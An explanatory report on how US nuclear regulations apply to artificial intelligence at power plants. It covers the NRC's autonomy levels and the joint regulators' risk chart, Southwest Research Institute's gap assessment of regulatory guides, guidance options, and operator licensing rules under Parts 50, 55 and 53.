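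Their chart plots autonomy on the horizontal axis and the significance of a failure on the vertical axis. Systems on the left assist or augment a person's decisions, corresponding to the NRC's Levels 1 and 2, and systems on the right make decisions themselves, corresponding to Levels 3 and 4. The axes form four regions, and the same AI model for pumps can fall into any of them, depending on how much the licensee lets it do and which pump it is attached to. The main feedwater pumps are generally not safety-related, but the emergency pumps that take over when the normal supply fails are.

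| Region | Autonomy | Effect of a failure on safety or security | Pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Lower | Minimal or none | Reports on a main feedwater pump, or recommends slowing it |
| Two | Higher | Minimal or none | Controls a main feedwater pump |
| Three | Lower | Could be significant | Recommends when to service an emergency pump |
| Four | Higher | Could be significant | Controls an emergency pump |

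Developers may have the most flexibility in region one. A system that moves from region one to region two depends more on its owner to keep the model up to date and follow an agreed process for changing it, because people have less time to step in when it goes wrong. A system that controls the visitor centre's heating also belongs in region two.

In region three, people can check what the AI produces before anyone acts on it. The regulators' examples are systems that help design or maintain safety equipment. If a model recommended servicing an emergency pump every 18 months instead of every 12, engineers would have weeks to examine the reasoning. But if they missed a mistake, it might stay hidden until the pump was needed in an accident, so the regulators want a robust process for verifying the output. They also warn of common-cause failure. For example, several reactors that relied on the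 same model could all extend the interval wrongly.

In region four, a person might be able to check the AI's output in principle, but not soon enough. The regulators' example is AI that optimises control and protection. Either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to make up for its failure. For the emergency pump, the backup could be a conventional circuit that starts the pump whenever the water falls below a fixed level, regardless of the model's output.

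Regions three and four therefore differ in how much time people have to check the AI's output. A system that only recommends usually leaves more time for checking than one that acts. But suppose an AI tells operators to start an emergency pump and they have 20 seconds to respond. Because they make the decision, the system is at Level 2 and in region three, yet they can hardly verify anything in that time. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC do not say whether formal authority or available time should determine the region when the two conflict. Time seems the better guide, since approval from someone who has had no chance to check adds little protection.

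The regulators named the two halves of the horizontal axis "Insight/Collaboration" and "Operation/Full Autonomy", after the NRC's levels, and referred readers to the 2023 plan for more on the terms. But under the plan's definitions, every system at the "Operation" level could affect plant safety, security or control, so applying them strictly would leave very little in region two. The chart makes sense only if the names refer to autonomy alone.

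### How a low-consequence system can raise the risk

Placing a system on the vertical axis requires predicting the effects of its failure, which can be indirect. The regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbine to see whether staff could do less maintenance. The turbine does not keep the reactor safe, so the AI appears to belong in one of the two lower regions.

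Suppose the AI recommends dropping some useful checks, and as a result the turbine starts to trip, or shut itself down, when nothing is wrong. At high power the reactor normally has to trip too, because the turbine is no longer using its steam. Each reactor trip depends on the reactor protection system working.

The expected number of protection failures is the number of times the protection system has to act multiplied by its chance of failing each time. If an AI system increased reactor trips from one every two years to one a year, it would double the expected number of failures without acting on any safety-related equipment. That number might still be tiny. The regulators note that existing engineering practices may not reveal this sort of effect.

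The same reasoning applies to the main feedwater pump. If a model running one pump makes a mistake, the likely result is a disturbance or an unnecessary shutdown, which the plant's protection system can handle. Region two seems right for this model, though each shutdown is another demand on the protection system. If the licensee installed the same model on every main feedwater pump, one flaw could stop them all and leave the plant dependent on its emergency pumps. The system would then be much closer to region four, even though its autonomy hadn't changed.

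How close is a matter of judgement, because the regulators drew no numerical line between minor and significant failures. They described the chart as one way to think about risk and did not say how to quantify it. They did offer some questions that bear on how to classify a tool: whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means. A model that only reports on the pump's bearings cannot introduce a fault into the pump. It can miss one, but a technician can check the bearings with a handheld vibration meter.

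### Later use of the two schemes

The joint paper makes the clearest later use of the NRC's levels, though it keeps only their names and merges them into pairs. The NRC had planned a more ambitious use in the contractor's report on autonomous operation. If that report appears, it would be the natural place to attach requirements to the levels or to replace them.

The NRC has scheduled five more public workshops and symposia on AI since the one in 2023, with dates from September 2024 to September 2026. Its descriptions of their purposes don't mention the levels, the four regions, or a revised version of either.

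## Which existing US rules fit AI badly, and how might the NRC fill the gaps?

Because neither sorting scheme imposes any requirements, a licensee proposing AI today must satisfy rules that the NRC wrote with people and conventional software in mind. The NRC hired the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a non-profit, to find out where that would cause problems. SwRI found few outright obstacles in the regulations. Most of the problems are in the regulatory guides, which are often written on the assumption that a person will do the work, or give reviewers no way to judge an AI that does it instead. The NRC has since considered what kinds of document might fill the gaps, but by early November 2026 it had not announced any.

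### How SwRI looked for gaps

The NRC started the assessment in June 2023, and SwRI's final report, *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*, came out in October 2024. According to the NRC, the assessment covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides across all programme areas.

SwRI read the guides before the regulations. Only the regulations are binding, but SwRI noted that guides were "frequently more detailed than regulations", according to Nuclear Engineering International. For example, a regulation might require a plant to test its emergency pumps, while the guide describes someone starting a pump and reading a gauge. SwRI collected passages in the guides that might clash with AI, then checked the regulations for conflicts. One drawback of this order is that SwRI may have paid less attention to regulations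 that no guide had pointed it to.

For each potential gap, SwRI asked three questions:

1. Could someone use AI within the scope of the guide?
2. Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
3. Does the guide help a reviewer enough in evaluating it?

A guide may rule out AI by describing one specific way of doing the work. Another may allow AI but give reviewers no criteria for judging it. The second problem is easier to overlook because nothing in the text forbids AI.

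SwRI identified 71 guides with potential gaps, fewer than one in seven. This count doesn't measure how serious the gaps are, because one guide on safety software could matter more than ten on routine record-keeping. SwRI was also anticipating problems, not counting applications that had failed.

### Putting a periodic test to the three questions

Suppose a plant has four pressure channels, each a set of instruments that can trip the reactor. Every three months, a technician takes a channel out of service, feeds in a known signal, checks that the channel trips at the right value and signs a record. The licensee wants to stop doing most of these tests. It has trained a model on how the four channels normally move together. If three of them read about 2,235 pounds per square inch and the fourth reads 2,250, the model flags the fourth.

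The licensee could use an AI model within the scope of Regulatory Guide 1.118, *Periodic Testing of Electric Power and Protection Systems*. The guide covers tests meant to find faulty equipment, and the model can find some of it.

The guide is probably flexible enough for an AI that sends the same test signal and records the same result, since it would replace only the technician. It may not be flexible enough for a model that only monitors the readings, which would replace the test itself. Such a model could detect that a sensor had drifted at normal pressure, but not whether the channel trips at the limit, because the pressure doesn't reach the limit in normal operation. The licensee would have to keep some of the old test or find another way to check the trip.

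The guide falls short on the third question. A reviewer would want to know how much drift the model misses and how often it flags a healthy sensor. Because the model judges each sensor by the others, the reviewer would also ask what happens if all four drift together. The guide doesn't cover these points because it was written for hand testing.

SwRI's last step was to check the regulations. Section 50.36 of the NRC's rules requires a plant's technical specifications to include tests, calibrations and inspections that keep equipment up to standard, but it does not require a person to perform them, so there is no conflict. However, the plant's own technical specifications probably name the test and its interval, so the licensee would need an amendment, and the NRC's reviewers would have to decide with little guidance what evidence was good enough.

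Dennis listed two earlier evaluations of machine learning that could inform requirements for modern AI. One dates from 2000, and the other is NUREG/CR-6895, a contractor's report on techniques for monitoring instruments while a plant is running.

### The eight categories

SwRI sorted the 71 guides into eight categories. The guides in this table are examples of what each category covers, and SwRI may have classified some of them differently.

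| Category | A guide of this kind | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | 1.45, on monitoring and responding to reactor coolant leaks | Detect a leak and start the response |
| Special computations | 1.145, on how radioactive material would spread through the air after an accident | Predict the spread from past measurements |
| Preoperational and initial testing | 1.68, on test programmes for new water-cooled plants | Run a system that the plant must test before start-up |
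| Habitability under autonomous operation | 1.78, on protecting the control room from a chemical release | Run the plant with nobody in the control room |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | 1.118, on testing electrical and protection systems | Carry out the test or make it unnecessary |
| Software for safety-related uses | 1.168, on verifying and validating safety software | Form part of a safety system |
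| Radiation safety support | 8.8, on keeping workers' radiation doses low | Advise on monitoring and write the reports |
| Training and human factors | 1.8, on staff qualifications and training | Take over tasks that staff now train for |

Periodic testing is the category with the most guides. It overlaps with implied manual actions, because guides in both categories describe a person doing something that software might do. If NRC staff wrote that an operator should compare two readings, for example, they may have cared only that somebody compared them. But a licensee that gives the job to a model is no longer following the guide as written and has to justify its alternative to the NRC.

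Special computations are difficult mostly because they are hard to evaluate. A conventional code solves equations for the flow of water and heat, and a reviewer can check each equation against the physics. A neural network's answer comes from thousands or millions of numbers adjusted in training, few of which mean anything on their own, so the reviewer has to rely much more on tests of the whole model and on the data used to develop it. SwRI considered the existing guidance generally insufficient for this kind of review.

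SwRI thought the software guides were adequate for AI, as for other software, but might need supplementing. The guides cover matters such as whether the code meets its written requirements and whether anyone has changed it without permission, which apply to AI too. But a trained model can perform poorly because of what it learned, even if the code that runs it is flawless.

SwRI expected that any AI in a safety system would need full preoperational testing, including tests of what happens when the software malfunctions. At this stage, it also wanted thorough cybersecurity testing for all AI systems, whether or not they were part of a safety system. A new plant has no operating records before it starts up, so its developer would have to train the model on simulations or on data from other plants. Tests before start-up would therefore provide little evidence of how well the model works in the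 new plant.

The habitability guides are meant to ensure that people in the control room have clean air, enough oxygen and low radiation, even during an accident. Conditions that are safe for people are generally also safe for critical equipment. If AI ever ran a plant with no one in the control room, the NRC could rewrite these guides to focus on protecting the equipment. This category seems the least urgent of the eight because it matters only at the highest levels of autonomy.

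Radiation safety is closer to present practice. SwRI saw commercial reasons for using large language models to track federal and state rules, follow monitoring programmes, recommend actions and perhaps write reports. The guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. Because the guides reflect NRC requirements, rewriting them alone would not remove the obstacle. State officials have taken an interest too. *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness* (Dennis, 2025) described how the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors had formed a working group on AI in radiation protection, which was due to make recommendations that spring.

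The last category concerns what people should still know once AI does part of their job. SwRI left open whether operators should train only on the controls they still use, and whether an AI system should have a switch that hands control back to them. If operators may have to take over at short notice, they need practice at tasks they hardly ever perform, which is an argument for training them on all the controls.

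### Why most regulations leave room for AI

Most NRC requirements specify what must happen without requiring that a person do it. For instance, Appendix B, the quality assurance rule for safety-related equipment, requires licensees to identify and correct problems promptly. A licensee may sort its problem reports by hand or with an AI model, but if a serious report goes unread for a month, the licensee has the same compliance problem either way.

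The regulations most likely to conflict with AI are those that mention or assume people. The best-known example is the requirement for licensed operators at a reactor's controls. Appendix B contains another, that safety-related work must be inspected by "individuals" other than those who did it. An AI could help the inspector by examining photographs of welds, but it's hard to read "individuals" as including software.

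The NRC also generally leaves the method of calculation open. In February 2025, Dennis summed up the study by saying that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov. But he said it became "a little more nuanced" when an applicant had to demonstrate qualities such as explainability. Under a flexible rule, a licensee can propose almost any method, but the reviewer has to work out case by case how much explanation or testing is enough.

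### The two exceptions

SwRI found two areas where the NRC does prescribe how to do the calculations: emergency core cooling and reactor vessel fracture toughness. For both, the regulations call for physics-based models with particular attributes.

Emergency core cooling systems inject water into the reactor if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. A licensee must calculate how hot the fuel would get in such an accident. When SwRI did its study, section 50.46 set a limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal cladding around the fuel. The licensee could follow a deliberately pessimistic method in Appendix K, or it could use a realistic model if it compared the model with experiments and estimated the uncertainty.

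The recipe specifies the physics in detail. For example, the licensee must assume that the fuel's leftover radioactivity gives off 20% more heat than a 1971 industry standard predicts. A physics code has a term for this heat, which an engineer can multiply by 1.2. A neural network that predicts cladding temperature directly from the size of the break has no such term, so nobody could show that it meets the requirement.

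The NRC might accept AI more easily as one component of a realistic model. An international benchmark exercise has been testing machine learning on critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which boiling water stops cooling the fuel effectively. A Westinghouse engineer presented the first results at the NRC workshop in September 2025. A physics code could keep its equations for mass and energy and use a trained model only for critical heat flux. The developer could compare the trained model's predictions directly with laboratory measurements, which would make it easier to defend than a network that replaced the whole code.

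The fracture toughness rules exist because neutrons make a reactor vessel's steel more brittle over the years. Cold water entering a hot, pressurised vessel in an emergency could then start a crack. One of the rules, section 50.61, contains an equation for how far neutrons raise the temperature below which the steel behaves in a brittle way:

shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f)

CF is a factor in degrees that depends on the steel's copper and nickel content, and f is the number of fast neutrons that have struck each square centimetre, in units of 10¹⁹. If CF is 100°F, the shift is 100°F when f is 1 and about 119°F when f is 2. The licensee adds the shift to the steel's original temperature and a safety margin, then compares the total with a limit, which is 270°F for vessel plates.

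This equation is only loosely "physics-based." Researchers obtained it largely by fitting curves to measurements on irradiated steel, so it is itself a small data-driven model. A neural network trained on more measurements might well predict the shift better, but an NRC regulation stands in the way because it specifies this particular equation.

A licensee can ask the NRC for an exemption from a regulation, but otherwise only a new rule can change the prescribed calculation. The licensing overhaul proposed in July 2026 includes the change to 50.59 that would let some licensees switch analysis methods without asking first. By itself, that change wouldn't excuse anyone from using a calculation that another regulation requires.

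### SwRI's six recommendations

SwRI thought writing new guides on issues common to many uses of AI would be more practical than adding statements about AI to the existing guides. The first four of its six recommendations are subjects for new guidance.

1. **Data quality.** Machine learning needs a lot of data, and the data must represent the range of conditions and the various states of the system. A model trained only on a plant at full power has learned little about start-up.
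2. **Systematic testing and documentation that cover rare events.** Nuclear safety depends largely on events that hardly ever happen, which are the ones most likely to be missing from the data.
3. **Fail-safe design.** An AI in a safety system should recognise when its input is very different from its training data, detect its own anomalous outputs, and have some way to correct errors or stop them from spreading.
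4. **Testing and documentation for computations and predictions.** Reviewers need to know how to evaluate a calculation that uses AI and how much supporting material to expect.
5. **Other federal agencies.** The NRC should examine how they handle AI.
6. **A pilot programme.** The NRC should evaluate the kinds of AI that the nuclear industry is likely to use.

Rare events are probably the hardest of these. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the developer relies on testing alone, the model must pass about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real emergencies, and no plant has records of 30,000 emergencies. The developer could run simulations, but then the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. This is a good reason to take fail-safe design seriously, because a backup that works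 regardless of the model reduces how much anyone has to prove about the model.

Developers usually test a model's predictions by setting aside part of their data, training the model on the rest, and checking that its errors are similar on both parts. This test is not enough either. It can be too easy when readings come a minute apart, because almost identical readings end up in both parts, and it can't show how the model handles conditions missing from the data. SwRI wanted AI practitioners to recommend further methods.

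Lamb named the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models for the NRC. The FDA has worked with its Canadian and British counterparts on principles for "predetermined change control plans", which Dennis cited in *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*. In such a plan, a medical device maker describes in advance how it will modify a machine learning model and check the result, so that it doesn't need a new approval for every modification within the plan. A nuclear version could be useful for retraining, which may now require a licensee to repeat the 50.59 test each time.

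### The working group's nine options

An NRC working group took up SwRI's recommendations and discussed nine ways of providing guidance. Dennis presented them to the industry in September 2025. The group preferred five:

- a staff desk guide, with working instructions for NRC employees;
- a research information letter, which passes research findings to the NRC offices that might apply them;
- interim staff guidance;
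- a NUREG report;
- a universal regulatory guide on AI.

They are listed from the simplest to produce to the most complex. NRC staff could write most of a desk guide themselves, but the others might need more outside help.

The group considered the other four options less desirable, given the known uses of AI and the technology's maturity in the nuclear sector. Dennis gave no other reason, but SwRI's findings and his own remarks suggest more specific objections to each.

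Revising the existing guides one by one would take up to 71 revisions. Many would have to address the same issues, such as data quality, and the NRC might easily handle them differently in different guides. The first guide could also be out of date by the time staff reached the last one.

The NRC could avoid much of the writing by relying on consensus standards, the technical standards that professional societies agree on, as it often has for conventional equipment. But SwRI found no widely accepted standards for AI, and found it difficult to derive practical guidance from the existing ones, which typically cover ethics, safety and transparency. A reviewer can't use a general requirement for transparency to decide whether a particular pump model is transparent enough.

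Leaving the rules and guidance unchanged would take no work at first, but applicants and reviewers would have to guess what an application should contain. If companies wait for clear guidance before applying, as NEI's James Slider had warned, a lack of applications is weak evidence that nobody needs guidance.

The case against new regulations is that the existing ones already mostly allow AI. Rulemaking is also slow, and the NRC has little experience with AI in regulated uses to base a rule on. The agency is also busy with the rulemakings that Executive Order 14300 requires.

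The group recommended working in phases, starting with topics where AI was likely to affect regulated activities soon, such as monitoring equipment during operation or cybersecurity. Each part of the NRC would choose the kind of document that suited its subject. For example, a desk guide might suit inspectors but would not help anyone develop a cybersecurity plan. Programme areas that had not yet decided what they needed could learn from the first documents.

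The working group wanted to start with guides on individual subjects, while SwRI wanted guides on issues that cut across them. The group's approach should produce something useful sooner, since the NRC can write guidance on pump monitoring without settling how to treat every kind of AI. But monitoring and cybersecurity specialists might define "enough data" differently, and a licensee whose AI involves both subjects would then have to satisfy two definitions. A short common guide on data and testing would reduce that risk, and the universal guide is still among the preferred options.

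### What the NRC has issued since

The NRC has not announced any document of the five preferred kinds that tells applicants or reviewers how to handle a licensee's AI. The closest is the draft report of the mock review, which the working group expected to become a research information letter. The NRC also wants a contractor to draft a framework for assessing AI's cybersecurity risks, one of the topics the group suggested starting with. Neither document would fully address the 71 guides, but both fit the phased approach.

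In November 2026, the NRC described the current framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with targeted areas where clarification or guidance "may be beneficial". It called SwRI's assessment a foundation for future work. Two years after the report came out, the NRC is still, in practice, leaving things unchanged, an option its own working group had placed among the least desirable.

### Is AI at US nuclear plants unregulated?

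*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) argues that the industry is adopting AI rapidly and "largely in the absence of any frameworks or processes of governance". It says regulators recognise the need for governance but have taken few concrete measures. This criticism covers the sector worldwide, and the most significant guidance its authors knew of was the NRC's 2023 plan.

The usual view is that existing rules apply to whatever a licensee installs, including AI. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) set out those rules for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They acknowledged that the NRC's framework doesn't explicitly address AI or autonomous control, but concluded that AI must meet the requirements for plant instrumentation because it has to run on a digital platform. Using AI for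 design or to set technical specifications would trigger further requirements.

Dennis took a similar position in February 2025 at an event co-hosted by the Stimson Center, a think tank. According to Nextgov, he said the engineering principles used to license today's plants were "a perfect starting point" for anyone considering AI for a regulated function in the near term.

Much of the AI that nuclear plants have installed can fairly be called unregulated, but existing rules would cover the systems that could do the most damage. A model that controlled an emergency pump, for example, would have to satisfy Appendix B, the technical specifications and the 50.59 test. A chatbot that searches maintenance records may face no NRC review. In June 2025, Hall and Bales described many of the industry's uses of AI as falling in non-regulated activities.

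The reply is weaker on what the rules require in practice. Appendix B obliges a licensee to verify the design of safety-related equipment, but nobody can tell from it how many examples a model should train on, or how much accuracy the model may lose before the licensee has to switch it off. Until the NRC settles such questions, its reviewers have the authority to reject a bad system but no agreed way to tell it from a good one, so they may also reject good systems.

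The best reason to write a new regulation rather than a guide is probably to require disclosure, which a guide can't do. If an AI tool falls outside 50.59, the licensee doesn't have to tell the NRC about it under that section. The NRC might need a new binding requirement if it wanted a full inventory of AI at plants, or reports of cases in which a tool misled maintenance staff.

Regulations seem poorly suited to setting technical criteria for AI. The two exceptions that SwRI found are both methods the NRC wrote into its rules. Appendix K still refers to a 1971 standard, and the embrittlement equation would hinder the use of a better model. An accuracy threshold or a list of approved model types would become outdated much faster than either. Guidance isn't binding, but staff can replace it more easily, and they would have to at the current pace of AI development.

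### What the industry wants

At the NRC's September 2024 workshop, NEI advocated a flexible framework that would encourage innovation while ensuring safety and transparency, according to Lamb. Two years earlier, NEI had asked the NRC to specify how closely the agency would be involved at each autonomy level. Companies want to know what the NRC will accept but also want to be free to use other methods, so the two requests are in tension. A regulatory guide comes fairly close to satisfying both, because it describes one acceptable method without forbidding others.

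In September 2025, the working group asked the industry whether it wanted the NRC to write the guidance or preferred to lead the work itself. The industry took the lead on the 50.59 test, for which NEI wrote the detailed method that licensees follow, NEI 96-07, and the NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.187. The industry knows its own AI tools better than the NRC does and might produce a document sooner. But it would be proposing the standard for its own products, so the NRC would need enough expertise to notice if the standard was too low.

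Until there is guidance from either side, Dennis recommended that companies talk to the NRC early, by meeting before they apply and by sharing drafts of topical reports. A topical report describes a method or product that several plants might use, so that the NRC can review it once and licensees can cite the result in their own applications. An AI vendor with customers at many plants could use one to get criteria for one kind of tool before the NRC has written general ones. Its usefulness would depend on how similar the plants were, because a review of a model trained on one plant's sensors might not apply to a plant with different sensors.

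### Have other countries updated their rules?

The NRC has been slow to adapt its nuclear rules to AI, but there's little sign that the countries it works with most closely have already rewritten theirs. The paper that the Canadian, UK and US regulators published in 2024 sets out principles but, as Nextgov noted, no specific regulatory steps. The three regulators also stressed that each country has a different regulatory framework, so agreeing on principles did not commit any of them to changing its rules.

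The NRC is also working with France's nuclear safety authority (ASNR) and GRS, a German nuclear safety research organisation. Their project is about using language-processing software in nuclear oversight, such as sorting the written descriptions in reports of plant events. It will produce a paper, not a rule for plant owners. The three organisations intend their method to be useful to technology developers as well as regulators, but the case studies come from their own work.

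At the International Regulatory Laboratory of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, experts from across the nuclear field examined the use of AI to monitor plants in real time. They defined the problem, developed a use case from it, and prepared a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The project released its report on this first cycle in 2026. Like the NRC's mock review, it lets regulators practise on an invented application but doesn't change national rules.

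These examples don't rule out that a country outside these groups has changed its nuclear rules. But the claim that other countries have moved ahead of the United States needs support from a specific rule, not just joint papers and mock cases.

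## Do the rules allow AI to replace a licensed reactor operator?

The rules do not allow AI to replace a licensed operator at today's US plants. An AI may advise the people in the control room, and it may be able to adjust the reactor's power while they watch. But every shift needs a minimum number of people with NRC licences, and one of them must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that took effect in April 2026, relaxes the operator requirements for some advanced reactors but still makes a person responsible at all times. The NRC has also proposed a rule that would let developers propose autonomous operation for microreactors, which are very small reactors that might power a mine or a military base. That rule was not yet final in autumn 2026.

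### Who has to be in the control room

Section 50.54 sets conditions on every licence to operate a power reactor. According to the eCFR text of June 2026, a licensee may not let "anyone who is not a licensed operator or senior operator" work the controls. The main exception is for trainees under supervision. "Controls" here means only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away.

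Control rods count as controls, but a feedwater heater doesn't, even though colder feedwater can raise the reactor's power. Staff may operate equipment like the heater, which affects power indirectly, only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls.

A licensed operator must be "present at the controls at all times during the operation of the facility". While the reactor is running, a senior operator, who is licensed to direct other operators as well as to handle the controls, must also be in the control room. The section sets minimum numbers for each shift, including these:

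| Plant | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, shut down | 1 | 1 |
| One reactor, running | 2 | 2 |
| Two reactors running, one control room | 2 | 3 |
| Two reactors running, two control rooms | 3 | 4 |
| Three reactors running, three control rooms | 4 | 6 |

The NRC licenses reactor operators under Part 55 of its regulations. A candidate must complete the plant's training, be medically fit, and pass a written examination and an operating test. The eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* limits each licence to one facility and the controls named in the licence. FindLaw's *Conditions of licenses*, a copy of the same section, also requires operators to work a minimum number of shifts per quarter to keep the licence active, and to undergo drug and alcohol testing.

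An AI cannot apply for a reactor operator's license. Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, as published in the eCFR, applies to "any individual who manipulates the controls", and the Atomic Energy Act directs the NRC to license individuals as operators. Congress would probably have to change the Act before the NRC could license software. The NRC has more freedom to decide how many licensed people a plant needs and where they must be, because its own regulations set those requirements.

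### What three uses of AI would need

| Use of AI | Plant licensed under Part 50 or 52, including all of today's | Plant licensed under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the operators | Nothing new under the operator rules; an amendment if the 50.59 test calls for one | Nothing new under the operator rules |
| Adjusts power while an operator watches | Probably an amendment, and possibly an exemption | Allowed for following outside demand; less clear for other purposes |
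| Runs a small reactor with no one at the controls | An exemption or a new rule | Possibly allowed if an operator monitors from elsewhere; an exemption or a new rule if nobody does |

If an AI recommends moving the control rods slightly, and an operator checks the recommendation before moving the rods, a licensed person is still handling the controls. The licensee therefore only has to apply the ordinary 50.59 test to the tool.

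The Southwest Research Institute asked what operators should train for once AI does part of their work. A licensee might want to stop retraining them on a calculation that the AI now performs. But section 50.54 forbids it to reduce the scope of its approved retraining programme without the NRC's specific permission, so it might have to keep that training even if section 50.59 allows it to install the AI.

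An AI that adjusts power is a harder case. Many pressurised water reactors have automatic rod control, which moves the rods to keep the coolant near a set temperature. Nobody treats that as an unlicensed person handling the controls. "Anyone" naturally refers to a person, and an operator is at the panel, ready to switch to manual. A licensee could argue that an AI controller is just a better version of the same equipment.

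The argument is good if the AI only holds a temperature the operator has chosen. It is weaker if the AI decides to run the reactor at 92% power instead of 100%, because that is the sort of decision the NRC licenses operators to make. If the NRC took that view, the licensee would need an exemption from the rule on who may handle the controls. Even if it didn't, the licensee would probably need a license amendment, because the AI would affect how the plant controls a reactor function and could malfunction in ways the safety analysis does not cover.

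The consent rule raises a similar question because it doesn't specify how often an operator must agree to an AI's changes. If an AI changed the feedwater temperature 200 times overnight, the operator might have to agree each time, or one agreement at the start of the shift might cover them all. A licensee could reduce the uncertainty by having the operator approve a narrow range and requiring the AI to get approval before leaving it. Whatever the NRC decided, a plant with one running reactor would still need two senior operators and two operators on shift, because the AI does not count towards either number.

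### Asking for an exemption

Part 50 does not allow a reactor to operate with nobody at the controls unless the NRC grants an exemption. The NRC can do so if, among other conditions, the exemption would not put the public at undue risk and special circumstances justify it.

The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, which are not an official position, explain how a developer would request an exemption to use different staffing numbers. A developer following the Part 50 route can't request the exemption until it has its operating licence, which is very late to find out how many operators a plant needs. It can have the supporting evidence reviewed earlier by including it in the licence application or a separate topical report. The evidence must also be in the NRC's formal record. Staff may audit other documents, but they can't grant an exemption based on an audit alone.

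Staff judge these requests with NUREG-1791, guidance from 2005 that calls for performance-based testing of the proposed staffing. This works for a developer that wants to run a plant with three operators instead of six, because it can put three people in a simulator and see whether they cope. A plant with no operators has no crew to test, so its developer would have to rely on evidence about the reactor and its control system. The guidance was not designed to judge an AI.

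Regulating by exemption is also slow. Mike Franovich, then the incoming director of the NRC's research office, called it "inherently inefficient", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. He was talking about reactor regulation generally, but staffing is a good example because every developer of a small reactor is likely to ask for a similar exemption.

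### What Part 53 changes

The NRC published Part 53 in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026. NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026) later fixed errors in it. The rule is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. A company applying to build a reactor can choose it over the older Parts 50 and 52, but it doesn't relax any requirements for a plant licensed under those parts.

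Under Part 53, each applicant proposes its own staffing plan instead of following a fixed table of operators per reactor, and the plan becomes binding once the NRC approves it. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines two classes of plant, which determine how much the plan must rely on licensed people. In a "self-reliant-mitigation" plant, the design alone can limit the effects of an accident. Every other plant is "interaction-dependent" and needs individually licensed operators and senior operators, in numbers the applicant must justify with studies of how people would do the work.

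eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five conditions for the self-reliant class. The NRC must find, when it licenses the plant, that:

1. the plant meets its safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident;
2. the risk assessment shows that this holds for all the events the applicant has to analyse;
3. the analysis of what performs each safety function does not rely on a person for any of them;
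4. the plant responds to accidents using only features that credible human mistakes can't disable, and that don't need someone to work them by hand when equipment fails;
5. no important human action is necessary to provide adequate layers of backup protection.

A plant that meets all five can use a new kind of operator, the "generally licensed reactor operator". A regulation grants a general licence to everyone who meets its conditions, so these operators don't apply to the NRC individually. The company trains and examines them under NRC-approved programmes. *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires them to be able to carry out administrative tasks such as complying with the technical specifications. The licence lapses when the person leaves a job that may involve handling the controls.

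An early NRC draft of Part 53 provided for "certified operators", whom the Commission would not have licensed, but the final definitions do not include them. Everyone who handles the controls of a Part 53 plant therefore still has an NRC licence of some kind, which fits the wording of the Atomic Energy Act.

### How much a machine may do under Part 53

Even with the lighter licence, eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires a self-reliant plant to have enough generally licensed operators to monitor its reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times. These operators must receive the reactor's data, be able to send staff to a problem promptly, and be able to shut the reactor down immediately "from their location". The section doesn't specify where that is, which seems to allow an operator to work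 from another building or town. An engineer must also be available to help with situations that the procedures and training don't cover.

Part 53 allows the most automation in load following, which means automatically changing the plant's output to match demand in response to outside signals. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements—general* permits this if an operator, a cautiously set automatic protection system, or "an automated control system" can immediately refuse a demand that might challenge the plant's safe operation. An automated system could therefore accept or refuse a grid company's request for more power without human action.

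The provision doesn't mention AI, but Part 53 defines "automation" as a device or system that wholly or partly accomplishes a function or task, which is broad enough to cover a trained model as well as a system with fixed rules. A developer could presumably propose an AI for the job, but would have to show that the AI reliably refuses dangerous demands.

The load-following exception covers only signals from outside. If an AI reduced the reactor's power because it had detected a worn pump bearing, that wouldn't be load following, so the general rules would apply. As in Part 50, only a licensed person may handle the controls. The rule for other equipment that affects power is looser than the one for today's plants, because a licensed operator must be monitoring the plant but need not consent to the action.

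The five conditions test whether the plant depends on people. A plant can avoid that dependence through physics, as when a reactor's power falls by itself as the fuel gets hotter, or through software that does what an operator used to do. Taken literally, the conditions don't distinguish the two, so a developer might try to qualify for the lighter operator rules by giving an AI the operator's safety tasks. The AI would still have to meet the requirements on reliability and backup protection, which look much harder to meet with AI than with physics.

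### What developers have proposed

Developers began by asking for smaller crews. NuScale designed a plant in which up to 12 small reactors share a control room, a case that the table in section 50.54 does not cover. NRC staff first accepted a crew of six licensed operators and later, in 2021, a crew of three. The staff were willing to accept much smaller crews once they had evidence from simulator trials, but licensed operators would still run the plant.

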